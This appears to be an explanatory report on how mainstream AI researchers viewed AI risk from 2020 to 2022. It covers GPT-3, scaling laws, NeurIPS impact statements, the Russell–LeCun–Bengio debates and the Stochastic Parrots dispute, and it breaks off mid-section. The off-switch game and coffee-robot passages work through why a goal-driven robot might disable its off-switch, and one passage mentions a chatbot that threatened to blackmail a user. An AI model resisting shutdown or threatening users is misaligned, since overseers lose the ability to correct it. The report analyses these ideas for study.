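# Mainstream AI researchers and AI risk, 2020 to 2022

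## The research field when GPT-3 appeared

Between 2020 and 2022, machine learning researchers disagreed about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some considered this a serious research problem. Others thought it remote, or a distraction from the harm existing systems were already doing. The argument began before 2020, but it became more important that year, when OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks it hadn't been specifically trained to do.

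### What GPT-3 was

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To make a large language model, developers feed one a very large amount of text and gradually adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next "token", which is usually a word or part of a word. To write, the finished model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

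GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion.

Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a general model for a single task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They kept the model's parameters fixed and instead wrote a few examples of the task, typically between 10 and 100, into the prompt (the text that the model receives) and let the model continue. A translation prompt might hold ten English sentences, each with its French version, and then an eleventh English sentence alone.

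Prompting GPT-3 with an instruction or a few examples worked better than many people expected. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several, which beat fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. It could do three-digit arithmetic and use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition. It also failed at some surprising tasks. It did little better than chance at judging whether two sentences use a word in the same sense, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks from its training.

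### Why scaling changed expectations

GPT-3 was in large part a bigger GPT-2. Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters, data and computation while keeping the method much the same, and a few months earlier another OpenAI team had measured what it buys. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. When data and computation were plentiful, the loss followed a simple formula:

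L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and N_c a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, a reduction of about 5%. Similar laws held for data (exponent 0.095) and computation (exponent 0.050). The trends ran across more than six orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of them flattening at the top end, though they noted that this must happen eventually.

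Under these laws, the loss falls slowly as computation grows. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes 2^20 times the computation, roughly a millionfold increase. The result still made some researchers expect general abilities sooner, partly because a laboratory could estimate what a larger model would achieve before training it. The laws also indicated how to use additional computation. The best model size grew as computation to the power 0.73, so a laboratory with ten times the computation should make its model about five times larger and increase its data by less than a factor of two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces very large models such as GPT-3 to that advice.

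With GPT-3, small gains in prediction had come with large gains in ability. Across 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose with model size, and rose fastest when the prompt included several examples. If better prediction also produces general skill, and money buys better prediction, then progress does not require a new idea at each step. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a workshop on GPT-3 whose participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scale. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

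There were also good reasons for doubt. The scaling laws describe loss, and nobody had a law for predicting a model's abilities from its loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical models because their slope can differ between experimental settings. Brown and colleagues worked at the laboratory that had gone furthest with scaling, but they too wrote that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits", because the training weights every token equally and gives the model no experience of the physical world. They expected that scaling would have to be combined with other approaches, and their suggestions included learning objectives from human judgements and adding images.

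### Who counted as the mainstream

In this report, "mainstream" researchers are people who published at the main conferences or led the large laboratories, as distinct from those at organisations founded to study AI risk. The main conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and the meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The best-known mainstream researchers are Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses a similar criterion, reporting a survey of 524 people who had published at top AI and machine learning conferences.

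AI research was concentrated in North America. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) catalogued the 1,898 papers at NeurIPS 2020 in *AI Ethics Statements* and found that 67% had at least one author at a North American institution, while three had an author in Africa. Google alone contributed to 13% of the papers. About a third had both academic and company authors, so the field did not divide neatly into independent professors and industry scientists.

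### Harms, risks and routes to catastrophe

Three terms were central to much of the disagreement. Present harms are the damage that deployed AI systems already do, such as discrimination, abusive output, misinformation and energy use. One example is a hiring program that marks down women's applications. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a nuclear war or worse, such as terrorists using an AI system to help design an epidemic that kills hundreds of millions of people. Existential risk is narrower. It is the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power over the future. Such a loss could happen without any deaths, for example if people could never again overrule the machines that governed them.

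Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform well across the range of tasks humans can do. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, but a single system that could draft a contract as well as a lawyer and diagnose a patient as well as a doctor would be a candidate.

Misalignment is a mismatch between the objective an AI system pursues and what people want. A mild case would be a video site's recommendation program that maximises viewing time and so steers some viewers towards increasingly extreme material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a stranger example, an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them. No one had intended such output. It is unclear, as the report acknowledges, whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse. A researcher can accept that misalignment exists without thinking it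 will ever threaten civilisation.

The usual argument linking the mild case to the severe one is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a capable agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to run a shipping line would both do better with more computers, and neither could finish its work if someone turned it off. The argument does not require malice, but it does require a system that pursues goals, plans ahead and is capable enough for its plans to matter.

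A catastrophe could come about through misuse, accident or loss of control. In misuse, people use AI to do deliberate harm more effectively. In an accident, nobody intends harm, but a system fails where failure does serious harm. Arnold and Toner (2021) warned in *AI Accidents* that machine learning was fragile and was entering power plants, hospitals, financial markets and weapons. In loss of control, unlike an ordinary accident, the system may be working very well towards something people do not want, and they cannot stop it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reserves the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". It also includes passive versions, in which AI systems do nothing to undermine human control.

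The boundaries are not perfect. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that some dangers are neither misuse nor accident, such as AI upsetting the balance of nuclear deterrence between states. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that humans could lose control through sufficient disruption, without any AI system gaining it.

### What the GPT-3 paper discussed and left out

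Brown and colleagues included a section on GPT-3's broader impacts, covering misuse, bias and energy use. They had monitored online forums where people discuss fraud, malware and misinformation, and found much discussion of misuse after GPT-2's release but few experiments and no successful deployments. Professional threat analysts told them they had seen no change in the operations of well-funded groups, such as those with state backing. The researchers did not consider less skilled groups an immediate threat, but thought more reliable models could change this. They were worried that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones.

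In tests for bias, GPT-3 was more likely to complete a sentence about an occupation with a male word than a female one for 83% of the 388 occupations tested. It also used words such as "terrorism" more often with Islam than with other religions. Training GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with tens for GPT-2. A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. Once trained, GPT-3 used only about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of energy to generate 100 pages of text.

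The section does not mention loss of control, extinction, accidents in critical systems or the effect on jobs. Elsewhere in the paper, while discussing the limitations of their approach, Brown and colleagues remarked that useful systems, such as virtual assistants, might be better thought of as "taking goal-directed actions" than as making predictions. They were describing a way to make systems more useful, but people persuaded by instrumental convergence believe that the danger begins when systems pursue goals.

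The omission of loss of human control is probably not very significant. Brown and colleagues called the impacts of language models numerous and said they would focus on two main issues, with a brief look at energy. A model that lost coherence over long passages was also unlikely to escape human control. The section is good evidence of which dangers OpenAI's researchers thought relevant to GPT-3, but weak evidence of what they thought about its successors.

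### The NeurIPS impact statements

In early 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS began requiring all authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible good and bad consequences for society. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, describe a mixed reception, with little agreement on what individual researchers owed the public. A paper could not be rejected solely for a poor statement, but reviewers could flag ethical concerns. Thirteen papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers, and the conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that they were changed.

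Under the rule, nearly every author at a leading conference commented in writing on the social consequences of their work, which was unusual. Most of the statements were brief. Ashurst and colleagues found that they averaged 169 words, and that about 10% of all papers and 25% of theory papers in effect declined to comment. The GPT-3 statement was the longest, at 4,337 words. In a separate survey, most authors said they had spent less than two hours on their statements.

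Another team closely read a sample of 300 statements and found that the most common themes were bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%), followed by the environment, interpretability and labour. Ashurst and colleagues counted words across all the statements and found a similar pattern. "Privacy" occurred 403 times and "safety" 202 times, and none of the thirty most frequent words about society on their list refers specifically to catastrophe or extinction.

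A word count of this kind would miss a rare mention, and "safety" can refer to a self-driving car as easily as to a superhuman machine. More importantly, the rule was about the consequences of an author's own paper. An author presenting a slightly faster optimisation method could believe that AI might end civilisation and still see no reason to say so there. The statements show which concerns were familiar and respectable enough to put in a conference paper, but not how likely anyone thought a catastrophe was.

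NeurIPS required the separate section for one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The new checklist included questions on reproducibility, research ethics and whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts. Authors could put this discussion anywhere, but it now counted towards the page limit, which rose from eight pages to nine.

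Many researchers stopped writing impact statements. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched the NeurIPS 2021 papers for key phrases and found that 768 of them, or 32.9%, discussed societal impact. They then read 231 of these discussions closely. Of those, 36% focused at least partly on positive impacts, although the conference had asked about negative ones. About 14% mentioned malicious users, usually in connection with deepfakes, fake news or surveillance, though at least one raised biochemical weapons. Only 11% proposed any way to reduce the harm.

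The checklist is still in use, and the NeurIPS handbook (2026) makes it compulsory. The handbook's areas of concern include safety, security, discrimination, surveillance and the environment, but loss of human control over AI is still not a separate item.

### Opinion at the start of 2020

The idea that people might lose control of intelligent machines was already old. The mathematicians Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had both raised it in the mid-twentieth century. By 2020 it had a few prominent academic defenders, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the computer scientist Stuart Russell at Berkeley, whose book *Human Compatible* had come out in 2019. It was familiar enough that a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers had included a question about extremely bad outcomes.

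Few mainstream AI researchers worked on AI risk when GPT-3 appeared. The subject categories at NeurIPS 2020 give a rough idea of where their effort went. Algorithms accounted for 27% of accepted papers and deep learning for 17%, while "social aspects of machine learning", which included fairness and privacy, accounted for 4%. Some technical safety work was probably in other categories, so the 4% figure doesn't measure concern about losing control of AI. A researcher's choice of topic also reveals little about their beliefs, because people choose problems they can solve and publish, and in 2020 it was far from obvious how to run an experiment on losing control of a superhuman machine.

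## Public statements: Russell, LeCun and Bengio on losing control of AI

Stuart Russell warned publicly about losing control of AI, Yann LeCun said this was easy to avoid, and Yoshua Bengio held a view somewhere between theirs until 2023. Much of their disagreement was about instrumental convergence, especially whether a machine with a goal would try to stop people from switching it off.

### Russell and the Reith Lectures

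In December 2021, Russell gave the Reith Lectures, a series of radio talks that the BBC commissions each year from a prominent thinker. He was the first computer scientist to do so, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). The four lectures covered the AI control problem, autonomous weapons, the economy, and a way forward.

Russell saw no conflict between addressing present and future dangers. He was campaigning against weapons that choose their own human targets and could be built largely with existing technology. In an interview for the World Economic Forum (2022), he asked how many people would still be employed if everyone had a more cheerful twin who worked for nothing.

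Russell's argument about control begins with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers write down a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. A chess program, for example, maximises its chance of winning. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell called this model a mistake because outside games and laboratories people cannot state everything they care about, and a capable machine may damage whatever they leave out.

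Russell's main example was recommendation programs like the video site's described earlier. Social media companies expected their algorithms to get clicks by showing people more of what they liked. Russell, quoted in the New Statesman (2021), said the algorithms instead learned to change the users, because people with more extreme preferences seemed to be more predictable and so easier to get clicks from. Whether recommendation programs have this effect is an empirical question. The case against fixed objectives does not depend on the effect, but would lose its best real example without it.

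Russell proposed three design principles, listed in Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021). The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour, including commands, requests and doing nothing.

### Why a machine might leave its off-switch alone

The uncertainty is the important part of this proposal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses a simple model to explain why. In the model, a robot is considering an action but does not know how much its owner would value the result. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the owner to allow it or switch the robot off.

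Suppose the action is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4, and that the owner knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the owner | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4.8 more than acting, because the owner stops the robot exactly when the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Because the robot's objective is to benefit the human, and the human's decision is useful information about how to do that, the robot does not need an instinct for obedience.

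The robot has less incentive to wait as it becomes more certain of the result. If it puts the chance of a good result at 0.95, acting is worth 8.9 and waiting is worth 9.5, a gain of only 0.6. If it is completely certain, it gains nothing by waiting.

Human error also weakens the robot's incentive to wait. Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision equally often whether the action is good or bad. The robot in the table should still wait unless the owner is wrong more than about 44% of the time, but for the more confident robot the threshold is about 6%. Sometimes people would want a robot not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off-switch.

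The danger is a robot that is confident and wrong. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. The model also assumes that the robot can learn only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, find out more and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot still does not always defer to the human.

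In his 2022 essay Russell listed further problems. People's behaviour is an imperfect guide to their preferences. For example, a chess player who blunders did not want to lose. Different people also want different things. A machine might make its task easier by gradually changing what people want, as Russell accused the social media algorithms of doing.

### Pinker's objection

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued with Russell in a June 2020 conversation published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk. Pinker said the disaster stories required engineers who were brilliant enough to build a superintelligence but foolish enough to give it a single vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it. He pointed out that even a car has brakes and a steering wheel as well as an engine. He also thought that a machine that pursued one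 goal regardless of everything else would not be intelligent. In his view, the worry itself was harmful because it took talented people away from problems such as pandemics and climate change, and might lead society to reject a useful technology, as he thought had happened with nuclear power.

Russell replied that the number of goals made no difference. A machine that weighs a thousand goals still ends up with one ranking of possible futures, and that ranking will leave things out. Nobody listing human values would think to include the colour of the sky, but many people would be upset if someone changed it. When a machine optimises the listed items, it will often push the missing ones to extremes. On testing, he said that Intel had tried billions of multiplications on its Pentium chip and still missed a fault.

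This answers Pinker's complaint about single goals better than his point about testing. Engineers often miss faults and correct them later, as Intel did. Neither man had much evidence on the important question of whether people would notice a serious mistake in a very capable system in time to correct it.

Russell was also less pessimistic than his reputation might suggest. He told Pinker that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either solve the problem or restrict further development. He was reasonably confident that superintelligent AI would arrive by the end of the century, which was later than most experts expected. In 2022 he called existing systems' language understanding "brittle and often parrot-like" and predicted that the field would move away from relying on deep learning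 alone, so his warning did not depend on GPT-3 or on scaling. The warning was prominent enough that AI Impacts asked researchers to rate a version of the argument in its 2022 survey.

Russell kept to this position after ChatGPT's release. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), he recommended machines that are explicitly uncertain about human interests, and said that under certain assumptions people could prove they would be happy with the results.

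### LeCun and the coffee robot

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, had worked out his answer to Russell before GPT-3 appeared. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote an article for *Scientific American* arguing that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun posted it on Facebook, where Russell, Bengio and others debated it with him. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

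Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch it off on the way and the robot can prevent this, its best plan includes doing so, even if it has no survival instinct or wish for power.

Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, and there is a 1% chance that someone switches the robot off first. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.99 on average, and disabling it is worth 1. The robot gains only 0.01 by disabling the switch, but nothing in its objective counts against doing so.

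LeCun replied that designers would build in safeguards, and that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without them. In the example, a penalty of 0.05 for disabling the switch is enough, because it reduces the value of disabling it to 0.95 and the robot does better to leave it alone. LeCun compared such safeguards to brakes on a car. He also cited other defences, including the machine's vulnerability to physical attack and a second AI system built only to neutralise the first.

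The arithmetic supports LeCun in this case, but the safeguard could fail in others. If the chance that someone switches the robot off rises to 10%, the robot gains 0.10 by disabling the switch, and the same penalty is too small to deter it. A penalty for tampering with the switch also does not discourage the robot from locking the door so that nobody can reach the switch. Designers could raise the penalty and penalize locking the door too, but Russell thought there was "no hope" of working out the right objective in advance and putting it into the machine.

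LeCun accepted that the objectives designers set have unexpected effects, and said people must be able to update those objectives, as Facebook had done when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell thought the Facebook case proved his point, since the company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective.

Both had a point, since Facebook did make the mistake but could correct it because its recommendation software could not resist. In a passage of *Human Compatible* quoted in a review for AI and Faith, Russell accepts that the standard model works if people can easily reset the machine. LeCun's case therefore holds only if machines remain easy to reset even when they can plan ahead. The coffee robot is a reason to doubt that they will, though a toy example cannot show how likely the problem is in practice.

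LeCun also thought the discussion was premature. The AI systems of 2019 were trained in advance and then carried out their task, and he saw no good design for a machine that could devise new strategies in the real world. He wrote that until someone had such a design, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels".

### LeCun's own design

LeCun proposed such a design in his position paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", published in June 2022. Its abstract, which Benzon shared on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that could reason, predict and plan. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) had previewed the idea in February. The machine has a "world model", which predicts what would happen if it took various actions, and a cost module, which scores how bad each outcome would be. It then chooses the actions with the lowest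 expected cost.

One part of the cost module, the "intrinsic cost", measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine or the breaking of a built-in rule. Another part, the "critic", learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The intrinsic cost itself is fixed, which is attractive for safety because training cannot remove the machine's basic rules.

The difficulty is deciding what to write into the fixed module. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that the design could lead to controllable and kind machines only if someone first solved a hard technical problem with this module. A cost that rises when the battery runs low is easy to write, but one that rises when the machine deceives somebody is much harder, and a fixed module would preserve any mistake in it.

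The design also partly conflicts with LeCun's 2019 position that part of the objective should be trainable so that people could teach machines to behave. In the 2022 version, training improves the machine's predictions of the cost but does not change the intrinsic cost. Engineers could presumably still rewrite the intrinsic cost by hand, but a machine that plans ahead would have to let them, and LeCun and Russell had disagreed about whether it would.

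LeCun did not think language models would become machines of this kind. In an October 2020 Facebook post about GPT-3, he compared scaling up language models in pursuit of intelligence to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon. The February 2022 preview similarly contrasts a teenager, who can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with self-driving systems, which need millions of labelled examples or more and still drive less reliably. LeCun thought the teenager's advantage might be a model of how the world works, acquired mostly by watching it. A researcher with this view could be impressed by GPT-3 and still see no reason to worry about losing control of its successors.

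After ChatGPT's release, LeCun continued to say that alignment would be manageable and that detailed discussion was speculative until someone had a design for human-level AI. He has since left Meta, and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio described his earlier views in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read *Human Compatible* before it was published and understood its argument intellectually, but it did not change his belief that AI research was on a good course. Human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away" to him, and he thought it would probably work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safety measures for it. He was glad that some people studied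 AI safety, and he continued his own work.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for and found failures, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although Bengio thought its basic design had probably changed little apart from more computation and more or better training. The improvement was evidence against the view he had shared with LeCun and Russell that human-level AI needed major new ideas. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed an open letter calling for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

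Bengio's comments in the 2019 Facebook debate mostly support his later account of what he believed at the time. He wrote that the machines under discussion were "not for tomorrow" and that it was reasonable to think people would learn to give them the right values. But he found it hard to rule out AI systems that could defeat those efforts, and he wanted more research. He also liked Russell's idea of making machines uncertain about their objectives.

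In his 2023 essay, Bengio wrote that he had been "looking the other way" when it came to misuse and catastrophe. He was, if anything, too hard on himself. In 2019 he had raised misuse without prompting, warning that one greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous system and that AI could concentrate power in too few hands. His public work before ChatGPT was mainly about responsible development. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration on the subject in 2017 and 2018 and led a working group on it for the Global Partnership on AI from 2020 to 2022. In 2023 he mainly changed his mind about how soon to expect human-level AI and what he should do about it.

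Geoffrey Hinton gave a similar account when he left Google in May 2023. He said he had thought it would be 30 to 50 years or more before AI became smarter than people, but no longer believed this. One of his reasons, which Bengio repeats, was that digital systems can share what they learn far faster than people can.

Bengio has since made AI risk his main work. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI systems without goals of their own.

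### What they said about other researchers

Before ChatGPT was released, LeCun and Bengio, both Turing Award winners, and Russell, co-author of the field's best-known textbook, were already debating in detail whether people could lose control of AI. None of them dismissed the others as cranks. Their statements do not show how many researchers agreed with each of them.

Russell and Bengio gave different impressions of their colleagues' views. In an interview with Davis (2021), *'Yeah, we're spooked'*, Russell said AI researchers were "increasingly spooked" by their own success. The year before, he had told Pinker about a letter from a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who wrote that everyone had thought Russell was "nuts" five years earlier but that Russell had been right. Bengio wrote in 2023 that the arguments for setting the risk aside were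 still common among AI researchers.

Both could be correct, since concern can grow in a field while most of its members remain calm. Russell was also more likely than most people to receive letters from those who agreed with him. Researchers without a firm opinion had little reason to join the Facebook debate, and the BBC was unlikely to invite them to lecture on the subject.

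## Published papers: Stochastic Parrots and the dispute over which dangers matter

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the best-known paper of the period on the dangers of language models, argued that researchers were building ever larger models without giving enough thought to the risks. It does not mention losing control of the models. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, where her co-author Angelina McMillan-Major was a graduate student. Timnit Gebru and another co-author, Margaret Mitchell, had led Google's Ethical AI team, and Google had parted with both by the time the paper came out in March 2021.

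### The argument of Stochastic Parrots

"Stochastic Parrots" begins with the energy used to train language models. It cites an earlier study, which estimated that one way of training a model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That figure was not typical, because it included an automatic search through many possible designs. The same study estimated that an ordinary training run of BERT, a Google language model, used about as much energy as a flight across America. Bender and colleagues also asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the environmental effects of large language models when nobody was building similar models for their language, Dhivehi.

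Larger models also need more text, and developers were collecting more than anyone could document. If nobody knows what is in the training data, nobody can find the parts that cause trouble or hold anyone responsible for them. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they can document.

A very large collection of text can still leave people out. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In 2016, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a much larger collection to keep pages resembling those. Another widely used dataset excluded any page containing one of about 400 words, mostly related to sex, which would also have removed some writing by gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues concluded that the text over-represented dominant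 views, including racist and sexist ones. The text also stays fixed while social movements change how people speak.

Bender and colleagues also worried about wasted research effort. About 26% of the papers they sampled from leading language-processing conferences since 2018 cited BERT. Many researchers were trying to raise scores on tests of language understanding, but some models had done well by exploiting accidental clues in the questions. Bender and colleagues thought this work might not lead to machines that understood language, and that it took time away from methods that needed less data.

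The last step in the argument is that people who read a fluent sentence automatically imagine someone who meant something by it. They do the same with a language model's output, where nobody is trying to tell them anything or taking responsibility for whether it is true.

### What "stochastic parrot" claims

"Stochastic" means involving chance, and refers to how a language model picks each word. Bender and colleagues described such a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how they tend to combine, but "without any reference to meaning". By "forms" they meant the words themselves, as distinct from what people mean by them.

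This description combines several claims. It is uncontroversial that models of the time produced text from probabilities, and plausible that GPT-3 had no intention of communicating anything. The claim that the text is not grounded in any model of the world is more doubtful. Bender and colleagues inferred this partly from the training data, which contained only form. But text carries a lot of information about the world, and a system might predict text better by representing some of what the text describes. For example, predicting the next move in a written record of a chess game is easier if you keep track of the board.

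Most of the harms listed in "Stochastic Parrots" were already happening or close to it. A model could repeat stereotypes and abuse, reveal personal information from its training data, or fill an extremist message board with posts from imaginary supporters. Israeli police had already wrongly arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's machine translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper also says that users might ask a model for "dangerous knowledge", though its example is tax avoidance.

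"Stochastic Parrots" does not list loss of control among the dangers. It would have fitted poorly with the rest of the argument, since a system that only imitates language seems unlikely to pursue goals against human wishes. But instrumental convergence does not depend on understanding in Bender's sense, just as a chess program needs no concept of war to capture a queen in order to win.

### Gebru's departure from Google

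Gebru and Bender began the paper in September 2020, with McMillan-Major, Mitchell and three other Google researchers. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that the paper had passed Google's internal review and been submitted to a conference when, in late November, an executive named Megan Kacholia told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru's manager then read her a list of objections that he had orders not to send her. According to Gebru, one was that the paper described the technology too bleakly.

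Gebru replied that she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave once she had made arrangements for her team. She also emailed a group for women at Google's AI laboratory, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". The next day Kacholia rejected Gebru's conditions and ended her employment sooner than she had proposed, criticising parts of her email to the group.

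Google said that Gebru had resigned. Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, told staff in an email that she had threatened to leave unless Google met her conditions, and that Google had accepted her decision. He also said that the researchers had shared the paper a day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that the paper ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. The email appears in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

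Gebru said Google had fired her. "I hadn't resigned", she wrote in a tweet quoted by Information Age. In her email to colleagues, she said more than 30 researchers had received the paper for comment, and that she had told the company's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it.

Gebru said she would leave if Google refused her conditions, but she had not offered to go immediately, and Google chose the date. Dean's complaint about missing research also seems a weak reason for withdrawing a paper. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft had 128 references and mentioned some of the work on efficiency and bias. Authors can normally fix such gaps by revising, and the conference accepted the paper. It is still unclear who at Google decided to stop the paper, or why.

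In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, saying that she had taken confidential documents. According to Simonite's sources, she had been searching her work email for notes on incidents of alleged discrimination. The published paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". It does not list the other three Google researchers, though Bender (2022) later credited them by name in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*.

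### Where bias comes from

Gebru had already argued publicly with LeCun in June 2020. PULSE, a new program that turned blurred photographs into sharp ones, had turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. LeCun tweeted that machine learning systems are biased when their data is biased, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru replied that "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias", and told LeCun to listen to people from marginalised communities who studied the subject. The Gradient collected the exchange.

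LeCun answered that he had never meant data was the only cause of bias. He listed others, including a system's objective and how people used it, but maintained that data was the main source in modern systems. He also asked for a less emotional discussion. Many researchers found this condescending to Gebru, an expert on bias, and she ended the conversation.

The effects of training data and program design are hard to separate. If 80% of the faces in a training set are white, and a blurred picture could equally well show a white or a black person, a program designed to be right as often as possible will guess white every time. Its objective turns an 80% majority in the data into 100% of the guesses for such pictures. Either better data or a different objective would help.

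LeCun thought it was premature to worry about losing control of AI, but he also disagreed with Gebru about present harms. The field was therefore not simply divided between people who cared about present harms and those who cared about loss of control.

### Goldberg's criticism

Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher, had partly taken Gebru's side in June, pointing out that systems can amplify small biases in their data. When the final version of Stochastic Parrots appeared online in January 2021, he endorsed most of it and recommended it, but he raised two objections in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (Goldberg, 2021).

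Goldberg thought the paper, subtitled "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", was wrong to blame size, because small models can also be wasteful, biased and trained on bad data. He warned that blaming size might lead people to assume that small models were safe. By his account, Gebru replied on social media that "size" included the amount of training data. Goldberg answered that the paper showed only that more data did not guarantee quality, not that it was harmful.

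Goldberg was right that small models can do most of the same damage, but he overstated the point when he wrote that none of the paper's concerns was about size. Bender and colleagues cited evidence that larger models are more likely to reveal personal information from their training data. Larger datasets are also harder to document.

Goldberg also objected on political grounds. He read the paper as saying that models should reflect the world as its authors wanted it to be, and thought it should have acknowledged the alternative, which is to model language as people use it. A historian might want to keep the prejudices in old newspapers, and a program that has never seen a slur cannot detect one. A commenter on his essay cited Bender's reply on Twitter that web text is not a natural sample of how people use language. Goldberg later said he had meant only that a model of Reddit should reflect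 Reddit. That approach would suit the historian, but not a company that wants one model to serve everybody.

### Bowman on understating what models can do

Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, raised a different objection in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). He agreed that hype was a serious problem but argued that researchers often overcorrected, making current models sound weaker than they were.

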